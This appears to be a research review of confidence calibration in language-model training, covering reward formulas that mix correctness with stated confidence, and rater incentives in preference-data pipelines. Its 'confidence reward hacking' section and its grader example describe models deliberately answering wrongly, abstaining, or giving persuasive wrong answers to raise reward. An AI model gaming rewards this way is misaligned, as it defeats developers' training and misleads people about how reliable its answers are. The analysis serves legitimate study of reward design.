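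A model can match the raters' votes perfectly and still not give the probability that an answer is correct. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains that a 60/20/10/10 vote split gives that probability only if the leading answer is correct 60% of the time among all questions with that split.

### Predicting where people disagree

A judge model can be calibrated on average and still fail to predict which items people disagree on. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had language models predict what share of annotators would give a particular label. The items covered hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot responses. They compared ordinary chat models with "reasoning" models, which developers train by rewarding final answers that a program can check, mostly in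 maths and coding. This training rewards the top answer, so it might teach a model to treat every question as having a single right answer.

On items with a close split, the reasoning models' predictions were nearer to the true shares than the chat models' in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models' predictions were nearer in 62% of comparisons, but better tracked which items people disagreed about in only 40% of them. Asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step before answering usually helped, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where the two kinds of model differed. The reasoning models' outputs mostly relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat models' outputs took people's different backgrounds into account.

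A model can do well on the test on close splits by answering close to 50% on every item. Ni and colleagues chose items where between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority, so a model that always answered 50% would never be wrong by more than 17 points. The language models' average errors ranged from 19 to 29 points. The reasoning models may therefore have done badly because they gave more extreme answers, whether or not they were worse at recognising disputes. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because it compares finished models from 2024 and early 2025 that share a base but differ in more than one part of their training.

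Ni and colleagues also trained two much smaller models directly on human vote shares. For hate speech, these models' predicted disagreement correlated with actual disagreement at 0.43 and 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best untuned language model. For preferences between chatbot responses, the task closest to a judge model's job, the correlations were 0.00 and 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best untuned model. The true correlations may be somewhat higher, because a handful of votes per item is a noisy measure of disagreement. Still, the results suggest that training on vote shares doesn't automatically teach a judge which responses people will disagree about.

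The way a model expresses its prediction can also bring it closer to the annotators' votes while making it worse at predicting the majority label. The researchers either asked the model directly for the share of annotators who chose a label, or asked ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. Asking for the share gave predictions closer to the votes in more than 90% of comparisons, but predicted the majority label better in only 28%. A developer who chose between the two methods by their accuracy on the majority label would therefore usually pick the one that predicts disagreement less well.

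## Rewarding a model for its answer and its stated confidence

When developers train a policy on questions with checkable answers, they usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the policy's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.3 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the policy should always guess. If the policy must also state its confidence, it gets the same reward for writing 30% as for writing 99%.

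*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites Kalai and colleagues as arguing that rewarding only correctness encourages this guessing and so leads to high rates of hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact. Kalai and colleagues consider a quiz in which a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 70% chance of being right would then have an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 for answering, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance, the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer.

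The model's choice shows only whether its confidence is above or below t. To train the model's stated confidence, the developer needs a reward that depends on the stated number.

### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If q is the stated confidence, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

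$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

A policy that states 50% earns 0.75 if it is right and −0.25 if it is wrong. If its answer has a chance p of being right, it expects

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

If an answer has probability p of being correct, stating p as the confidence gives an expected reward of p². Stating any other number lowers the expected reward by the square of its difference from p. For three possible answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected rewards with honest confidence are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the policy does best by giving the most likely answer and stating 50% confidence.

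The reward must include the point for a correct answer. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest policy with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.25, while one that gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

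Replacing the Brier penalty with the log score brings the problem back, even with the point for correctness. At p = 0.5, an honest report earns 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still earns 0. The deliberately wrong answer earns more whenever p is below about 0.65. This happens because the log penalty has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so one point for correctness is enough to offset it.

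Damani and colleagues showed this failure in a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. After training with the log version, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. With the Brier version, it made real predictions, was right 34% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

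### Accuracy and calibration after training

For their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two kinds of question. The questions in one set, adapted from HotpotQA, require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The other set is maths problems with numerical answers. They tested each model on new questions of the same kind and on several other datasets.

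| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (untrained) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | 0/1 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Combined | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | None (untrained) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths | 0/1 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | Combined | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

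The model trained on HotpotQA with the 0/1 reward stated at least 90% confidence in almost every answer, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The combined reward fixed most of this while lowering accuracy on familiar kinds of question by less than one point. On other datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 to 25 points.

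The improvement comes mostly from the reward. The combined model's prompt also included an instruction to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, which could have helped by itself. But the same instruction lowered the 0/1 model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, and the combined model still had an ECE of 0.09 without the instruction.

A developer could instead keep the 0/1 reward and train a second model to predict which answers are right. On familiar questions this worked nearly as well as the combined model, with an ECE of 0.07 for HotpotQA and 0.10 for maths. For maths, the second model was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration was worse on unfamiliar datasets, though in one comparison only slightly. The developer also has to run two models. Giving half a point for abstaining, a simpler way to discourage guessing, left the ECE on HotpotQA at 0.31.

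Damani and colleagues found similar results with two other models. Both models' accuracy stayed within a point of the 0/1 version's on HotpotQA. ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for one model, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the other.

A later comparison found a larger drawback. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on maths problems with each reward and tested them on six sets of maths questions, some from competitions.

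| Model | Accuracy, 0/1 | Accuracy, combined | ECE, 0/1 | ECE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Lee and Lee were testing the combined reward as a competitor to their own method, so they had less reason to look for the settings that suit it best. But the formula suggests how the combined reward might hurt accuracy on hard questions. If a model has probability p of being right and reports that probability honestly, its expected reward is p². Raising p from 10% to 20% therefore adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 under the 0/1 reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The combined reward thus rewards improvement least where the policy is weakest. Neither group tests this explanation, and on unfamiliar datasets two of Lee and Lee's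 three models were more accurate with the combined reward than with the 0/1 reward.

Lee and Lee's own method asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalises a gap between the two numbers when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This recovered much of the lost accuracy and lowered the ECE further. However, the extra penalties reward the model for understating its confidence. If each had a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would score best by reporting 40%. Understatement can improve the calibration of an overconfident model without making it better at recognising its mistakes. This may partly explain why, on unfamiliar datasets, the ECE fell for all three models but only one got better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

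### Confidence reward hacking

Tan and colleagues call the failure in the toy task "confidence reward hacking": a model answers wrongly or abstains on purpose because it can then get a higher reward by stating low confidence. They work out which rewards prevent it. Their definition covers any reward that gives f(q) for a correct answer and g(q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence.

A safe reward has to meet three conditions. Higher confidence must never reduce the reward for a right answer or increase the reward for a wrong one. Stating p must be a best report. And a model that reports honestly must never expect to earn less by giving an answer that is more likely to be right. Tan and colleagues prove that a smooth reward meets all three exactly when

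$$\frac{f'(q)}{q-1} = \frac{g'(q)}{q} \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

where f(0) and g(0) are the values that the rewards approach as the confidence goes to zero.

The equation on the left makes honesty optimal because, when q equals p, the expected gain from raising q slightly if the answer is right balances the expected loss if it is wrong. The condition on the right compares the rewards for a right and a wrong answer given with almost no confidence. If the right answer earned less, the model could increase its reward by answering wrongly on purpose. Checking the condition at zero confidence is enough because the advantage of being right never shrinks as confidence rises.

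Damani and colleagues' reward only just passes, because f(0) and g(0) are both 0. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, f(0) falls to −1, below g(0), and the reward is no longer safe. A model then earns more on average by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 whenever its chance of being right is below 50%.

The same theory shows that the combined reward is a weighted average of scores on the quiz of Kalai and colleagues, taken over every possible penalty. Suppose the developer draws the quiz's threshold t, which sets the penalty for a wrong answer, at random and has the model answer if its stated confidence q is above t and abstain otherwise. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging over thresholds in this way always gives a safe reward. If low thresholds are more likely than high ones, with a density of 2(1 − t), the average reward is 2q − q² for a right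 answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the combined reward.

To see whether models exploit unsafe rewards in practice, Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on four datasets. These are its accuracies on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Combined | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Combined, Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
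| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern for a model that stops answering where its confidence is lowest. Some outputs were "Unknown" with zero confidence.

The damage varied greatly between datasets. Both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems, but doubling the penalty had hardly any effect on another. Damani and colleagues had also trained a model on HotpotQA with the log version, and its accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 59.5%. A developer who sees no hacking with an unsafe reward on one dataset therefore can't assume that it will be harmless on the next.

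A developer can make the log score safe by giving it a small enough weight and limiting how close the stated confidence can get to 0 or 1. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the smaller weight alone kept accuracy close to that of the 0/1 reward. But a reward that is safe in their sense can still train a model badly. One of their safe rewards, which penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, reduced accuracy on medium-difficulty problems in one maths dataset from 39% to 23%.

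### Correct minus stated probability

If the possible answers are few and known in advance, a model can give a probability for each. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) trained a small model of this kind in two ways. The supervised version was trained on the target probabilities for each question, using a loss that adds the log and Brier scores.

The reinforcement learning version sampled 32 answers to each question from the model's probabilities. The reward for each answer was 1 if it was correct or 0 if it was wrong, minus the probability the model gave that answer. Training then raised the probability of answers whose reward was above the average for the 32.

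Suppose the correct answer to many similar questions is A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, but the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 for A and 0.1 each for B and C, so training moves probability from A to B and C. It stops once the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, because the average reward for every answer is then 0. Gan and colleagues show that, on average, these updates follow the gradient of the Brier score over all the options, so the method trains the whole distribution even though it scores one answer at a time. With the 0/1 reward, training would move all the probability to A.

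The formula would be useless for paying raters, because someone who earned a dollar for a right answer, minus their stated probability, would always state 0. Gan and colleagues avoid this problem because their training treats each reward as a fixed number and changes only how often the model samples each answer.

On about 10,000 test questions, the reinforcement learning version was right 71.7% of the time and the supervised version 72.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The reinforcement learning version had a lower ECE (0.076 against 0.093), but it was more likely to commit to an answer when the question lacked the necessary information. The first 200 of its 1,000 training steps were supervised. Since the supervised loss included a log score, the two versions also differ in scoring rule, not only in type of training.

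Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, derive the same link to the Brier score and conclude that developers should use supervised training when they know the right answer. Supervised training has the same optimal output as reinforcement learning, without the noise from drawing answers at random. Reinforcement learning is useful when feedback covers only the answer the model chose. For example, if the model sends a court document to the wrong department, the developer may learn that the choice was wrong but not which department was right. A rater who approves or rejects a single response gives the same kind of feedback. Antunes and colleagues don't test the two methods against each other.

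### One answer and one number

The combined reward covers only the policy's answer and its stated confidence in that answer. Damani and colleagues point out that scoring every possible answer is usually impractical when the policy writes free text. But like a rater's "A, 50%", such a report doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers, which matters when one of them would be dangerous to miss.

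Damani and colleagues asked a model the same question many times and collected its different answers with their confidences. On HotpotQA, the average confidences for the different answers added up to about 1, as they should when only one answer can be right. On unfamiliar datasets they often added up to more than 1, so the model was assigning high confidence to contradictory answers.

The reward also makes it harder for a reader to learn about the second most likely answer by asking again. A policy with credences of 0.5 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.2 in C receives an average reward of 0.25 for "A, 50%" and 0.09 for "B, 30%", so B should gradually disappear from its answers as training succeeds.

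SanSi doesn't have this problem, because it gives a probability for every option and its reward trains all of them. For crowd-labelled questions, Gan and colleagues replaced the 1 or 0 for correctness with the share of annotators who chose the answer, so the model learned to predict the vote distribution. The match was rough, since on 766 test questions about 29% of the model's probability would have had to move to other options to match the crowd's votes, compared with 28% for the supervised version. This approach needs a fixed list of options, which a chatbot answering an open question doesn't have.

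### When the grader can be wrong

If a person or a judge model decides which answers count as correct, p in all these formulas becomes the chance that the grader will approve the answer. The earlier marker formula applies, but the policy also chooses which answer the grader sees.

Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance, but B is more persuasive. The grader approves A 90% of the time if it is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. For B, these rates are 95% and 70%. The chance of approval is then 0.58 for A and 0.80 for B. The expected combined reward is about 0.34 for "A, 58%" and 0.64 for "B, 80%", so the policy maximizes its reward by giving the worse answer with a stated confidence of 80%.

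The 0/1 reward would also favour B, so the combined reward doesn't cause the wrong choice. But it does make the stated confidence seem more trustworthy. If the developer checks calibration against the same grader, the policy will look perfectly calibrated because the grader approves 80% of such answers, even though only 40% are right.

Random grading errors do less harm. As with raters, they leave the best answer unchanged and only move the best confidence to report towards one half. If the grader is wrong 20% of the time, a policy that is certain of its answer should report only 80% confidence.

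The experiments on stated confidence mostly avoided this problem by using stored answers. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by whether they matched the stored text exactly. This method is slightly unreliable because it marks a right answer in different words as wrong, so a well-trained policy's confidence should include the chance that its wording matches the stored text. For maths, they kept only problems with numerical answers because errors by the automatic checker could make training unstable. Tan and colleagues list grading noise as a limitation and warn that it may affect the confidence models learn. None of these experiments deliberately introduced grading errors to measure that effect.

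Antunes and colleagues provide a real example of confidence based on a fallible grader, though they used supervised training. They trained a model to sort legal documents into 28 types, using labels from the language model that already did this job. The new model agreed with the old one on 91% of test documents, with an ECE of only 0.011. As they acknowledge, this measures agreement with the old model, not accuracy against human labels. When the new model is 90% confident, the old one would agree about 90% of the time, but both could be wrong.

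Gan and colleagues used a judge model, SanSi, as the only source of reward for a second model that answered questions. Neither model saw the correct answers. SanSi processes each question in up to eight passes through the same layers, and stopping it early makes it a weaker judge. With all eight passes, the second model's accuracy rose from 37% to 52%. With one pass, its accuracy stayed at about 37%, while its answers became twice as long. The second model did not state its confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weak judge would also have taught it to be confident in answers that the judge wrongly approved.

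A developer could test this on questions with known answers by training one policy on the true grades and another on grades with errors added, then comparing each policy's confidence with the truth. If a random 20% of the grades are wrong, a confidence of 70% should fall to about 62%. A more important test would make the errors depend on something the policy controls, such as answer length or tone. The earlier correction for known error rates would also work for the combined reward if those rates stayed fixed, but a policy that learns to produce answers its grader misjudges will change the rates as it trains.

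## What preference-training pipelines have done with raters' uncertainty

Most training on human preferences has no stored answers to grade against, so it depends on raters. Developers' published descriptions of their pipelines show what raters could express, how much of it was used in the judge model's loss, and how the developers chose and checked the raters.

### A loss that could have taken probabilities

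*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. Raters could prefer either clip, call the two equally good or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers dropped the "can't compare" answers and stored the rest as a distribution μ over the two clips: (1, 0) if the rater preferred the first, (0, 1) if the second and (0.5, 0.5) if neither.

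Their judge model gave each clip a total reward and turned the difference between the totals into a probability P that a person would prefer the first clip. A difference of 1, for example, becomes 73%. The loss for each comparison was

$$-\mu(1)\log P - \mu(2)\log(1-P)$$

This is the log score with a soft label, so if a rater had reported a 70% chance that the first clip was better, the researchers could have entered (0.7, 0.3) without changing the formula. But the form allowed only the values 0, 0.5 and 1.

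Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability that a rater prefers one option over the other from going above 95%, but it applies the same 10% rate to every rater and every pair.

Three years later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected finer reports and put less of them into the loss. Their raters compared summaries of Reddit posts and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The loss was the usual one for reward models, which depends only on the rater's choice:

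$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here r is the judge model's score for a summary and σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability.

The researchers used the confidence reports to select labels for comparing judge models. For each rater, they found the confidence level above which they expected the rater's choices to match their own 80% of the time, and they used only labels above that level. They could have used the same method to convert every confidence level into a soft label, but that label would have been the probability that a researcher agrees with the rater, not the rater's credence. They also tried leaving less confident labels out of training, but found that it was better to keep them.

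*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models trained to follow instructions. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers split every ranking into pairs. Nine responses give 36 pairs, each with a hard label. The pair containing the best and worst responses gets the same kind of label as a pair of neighbours that the rater could barely separate.

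### Why a margin is not a probability

Meta collected the strength of each preference for the chat model described in *Llama 2* (2023). Raters had to choose one of two responses and then call it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The loss included a margin, m, that depended on this rating:

$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

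With a larger margin, the chosen response must outscore the rejected one by more to reach the same loss. Meta tried two sets of margins and measured how often the judge model predicted the rater's choice.

| Rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
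| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The strength of a rater's preference is different from the rater's credence that the preferred response is better. A rater comparing two summaries that differ only by a typo can be 99% sure that the clean one is better, while thinking the difference is slight. If two answers recommend conflicting doses of a drug, a rater can be certain that one is much better but only 60% sure which. The lowest rating on Meta's form covers both raters who see almost no difference and raters who can't tell which response is better.

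The margin also changes what the judge model's scores mean. Suppose that on many similar pairs 70% of raters call response A significantly better, and 30% say the same of B. Without a margin, the loss is lowest when A's score is 0.85 higher than B's, and σ(0.85) is 70%, the share of raters who chose A. With a margin of 3, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 3.3, and σ(3.3) is 96%. Anyone who read that as a probability would think raters were nearly unanimous. Meta's researchers saw a related effect in which margins pushed the scores towards two extremes, so they suggested more work on calibration.

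A rating of "unsure" sets the margin to zero, so the loss treats the raters' least certain choices as ordinary hard labels. The judge model predicted those choices only about 55% of the time, so a soft label near 50% might have described them better.

The margin improved overall accuracy by about half a point. Meta removed it for the next generation of models because the gain shrank as the dataset grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce graded preferences to "chosen" and "rejected", and that no method of using the strength of a preference has become standard.

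One alternative multiplies the loss by the strength. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared the two methods at NVIDIA, with strengths of 1, 2 and 3. Judge models trained from scratch scored 91.5% on a benchmark called RewardBench with no margin, 91.5% with a margin and 92.7% with the multiplier. (Several of the same researchers later dismissed this benchmark as saturated and flawed.)

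If every rater reports the same strength of preference, the multiplier doesn't change the best scores. Otherwise, the model learns votes weighted by strength. Suppose 60% of raters find A slightly better, with a multiplier of 1, and 40% find B much better, with a multiplier of 3. The weights are then 0.6 and 1.2, so the model gives A a probability of one third and favors B, although most raters prefer A. That may suit a developer who wants to avoid strong dissatisfaction, but the one third is neither the share of raters who prefer A nor any rater's probability that A is better.

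### Selecting raters who match the researchers

For OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the labelling company Scale AI built test items on which several trusted raters agreed. It used quality-control questions to find poor workers and threw away their data. The researchers still found that raters had judged a different kind of quality from the one the model was meant to learn.

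Stiennon and colleagues responded by training raters to agree with them. New raters did paid practice comparisons, and for some they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They kept checking agreement during the project and fired the lowest performers. Raters earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they completed, so their main incentive was to keep the job.

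This kind of screening became common. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with other raters and with experts as the two standard criteria. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often applicants matched the researchers' rankings and sensitive-content flags, with a flexible cutoff of 75% for each. Meta gave applicants four tests. In one, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26.

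An applicant whose honest answers would match Meta's team on 80% of such questions has about a 23% chance of passing, if the questions are independent. If the applicant can foresee half of the disagreements, perhaps because the guidelines make the team's tastes obvious, and gives the team's answer on those, the expected match rises to 90% and the chance of passing to 81%, the same as for someone who honestly agrees with the team 90% of the time. The test therefore selects people who can predict the team's choices, whether or not they believe those choices are right.

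A test of agreement that ignores confidence gives raters no credit for reporting doubt. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement this way, except that they excluded any comparison on which the rater or the researcher was indifferent. If they used the same rule to decide which raters to keep, they rewarded raters for marking hard comparisons as ties. For example, a rater who matches the researchers on 85% of 60 easy comparisons and 60% of 40 hard ones has an overall rate of 75%. Marking all the hard ones as ties would raise the measured rate to 85%.

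A rater who predicts the researchers' judgement is sometimes doing the job as described. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, defined a good summary as one that they themselves would judge to be good. The labels from such a task become a problem when someone later treats them as independent evidence of quality, or as a sample of what people in general prefer.

### What the agreement figures show

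On one set of comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the gap could be due to chance rather than to raters having learned the researchers' shared tastes. Leaving out raters with poor agreement did not improve the judge model, so their labels must have contained some useful information that agreement with the researchers did not measure.

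Ouyang and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of screening when they hired a second group of raters from the same companies, without the screening test, to evaluate the finished models. These raters agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters, and both groups preferred InstructGPT to the older models at about the same rate. Screening therefore doesn't seem to have produced a group with unusual preferences between models.

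But two groups can prefer the same model equally often and still disagree about many individual responses. This comparison also can't show whether raters in either group chose against their own judgement.

### Graded answers and discarded disagreement

The rating form in HelpSteer2-Preference has six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (3), and an option to reject both responses. It has no option for a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage raters from staying neutral. Three to five raters judged most pairs. The researchers kept the three most similar grades for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. They removed pairs whose three kept grades were still far apart, and excluded pairs with a rounded average of zero from training.

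This procedure can produce false agreement. Suppose five raters see no difference between two responses and, with no tie available, pick one of the two "slightly better" grades at random. At least three must pick the same grade. The procedure keeps three matching grades, so the pair enters training as a unanimous slight preference. With only three raters, all three match a quarter of the time, and the researchers exclude the other pairs because their averages round to zero.

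Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.49 for the raw grades to 0.88 after all the filtering. The researchers took this as a sign of reliable data, but removing disagreement raises kappa whether or not the remaining labels are more accurate.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used much the same form and filters on over 40,000 pairs, with more than 6,400 raters. On general, science and coding questions, where Scale AI managed the raters, the grades clustered around "better" in either direction. On multilingual questions, where the company Translated did, most averages were close to zero. The researchers suggest that Scale AI "might explicitly or implicitly train annotators" to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual questions were easier, so the responses differed less.

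Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also managed the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, where the averages clustered near zero. The coding questions came from the same collection as the multilingual ones, yet their grades were strong. Scale AI may have changed its training between the two projects, or coding questions may separate good responses from bad ones more clearly. The researchers' uncertainty suggests that a developer who buys ratings may not know what its supplier rewards.

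Other recent projects discard disagreement more aggressively. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model that scores images, prospective raters had to match at least 16 of 20 verdicts by professional artists. Between 9 and 19 raters then judged each pair in the main dataset, and the developers trained only on pairs with "inter-annotator confidence" above 95%. If this means the share of raters who agreed, a single dissenter excluded a pair, since even 18 out of 19 is only 94.7%. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers several media, removed 15% of its samples because raters could not reach a consensus.

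*ResponseRank* (2025) tries to learn the strength of preferences. One of its datasets has four judgements per comparison, each marked as a clear or slight preference. To imitate ordinary data collection, the researchers trained on one randomly chosen judgement per comparison. They tested against majority votes and ignored ties, which made up 26% of the judgements, so even this evaluation covers only the top answer.

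Some developers now tell raters more about what a good answer should contain. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), giving raters guidelines and desired qualities written by a language model raised the judge model's score by 1.1 points. The full procedure, which also let raters use search engines and advanced AI models, raised it by 3.2 points. The extra information may have helped raters make better judgements, but it also gave them a clearer idea of which answer the developers expected, and the scores don't separate these effects.

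*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses an annotator's confidence in training, but the annotator is a small language model. In one experiment on harmlessness, training on the 30% of pairs the small model was most confident about gave 72.3% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for all its labels and 66.2% for human labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that discarding people's less confident labels made results worse. The two results are hard to compare because the annotators, tasks and measures differ. Both projects used confidence to decide which labels to keep, and neither trained a judge model to reproduce that confidence.

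### Undisclosed scoring and missing credences

The recent evidence comes mainly from open datasets and models. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, directly or through other companies. The open datasets contain no information about how those specialists are scored, whether hidden test items affect their pay, or whose verdicts form the answer key. InstructGPT's screening rules date from 2022 and are poor evidence of what OpenAI does now.

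Raters at OpenAI and Meta got work partly by matching the researchers' choices, and Stiennon and colleagues' raters could lose work by failing to match them. The published procedures show that this incentive existed, but the recorded choices don't show how far raters acted on it. If a rater's agreement with the researchers rises from 70% to 80% during training, the rater may have learned to spot inaccurate summaries. Or the rater may have noticed that the researchers like a certain style and begun to choose it while still thinking the other summary better. The dataset would contain the same choices in either case.

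Telling them apart would require knowing each rater's credences when they made the choices. Stiennon and colleagues' nine-point reports come closest, but the raters knew that the researchers were checking their agreement. Nobody can measure how much these incentives changed the labels without credences recorded in a way that can't affect a rater's standing.
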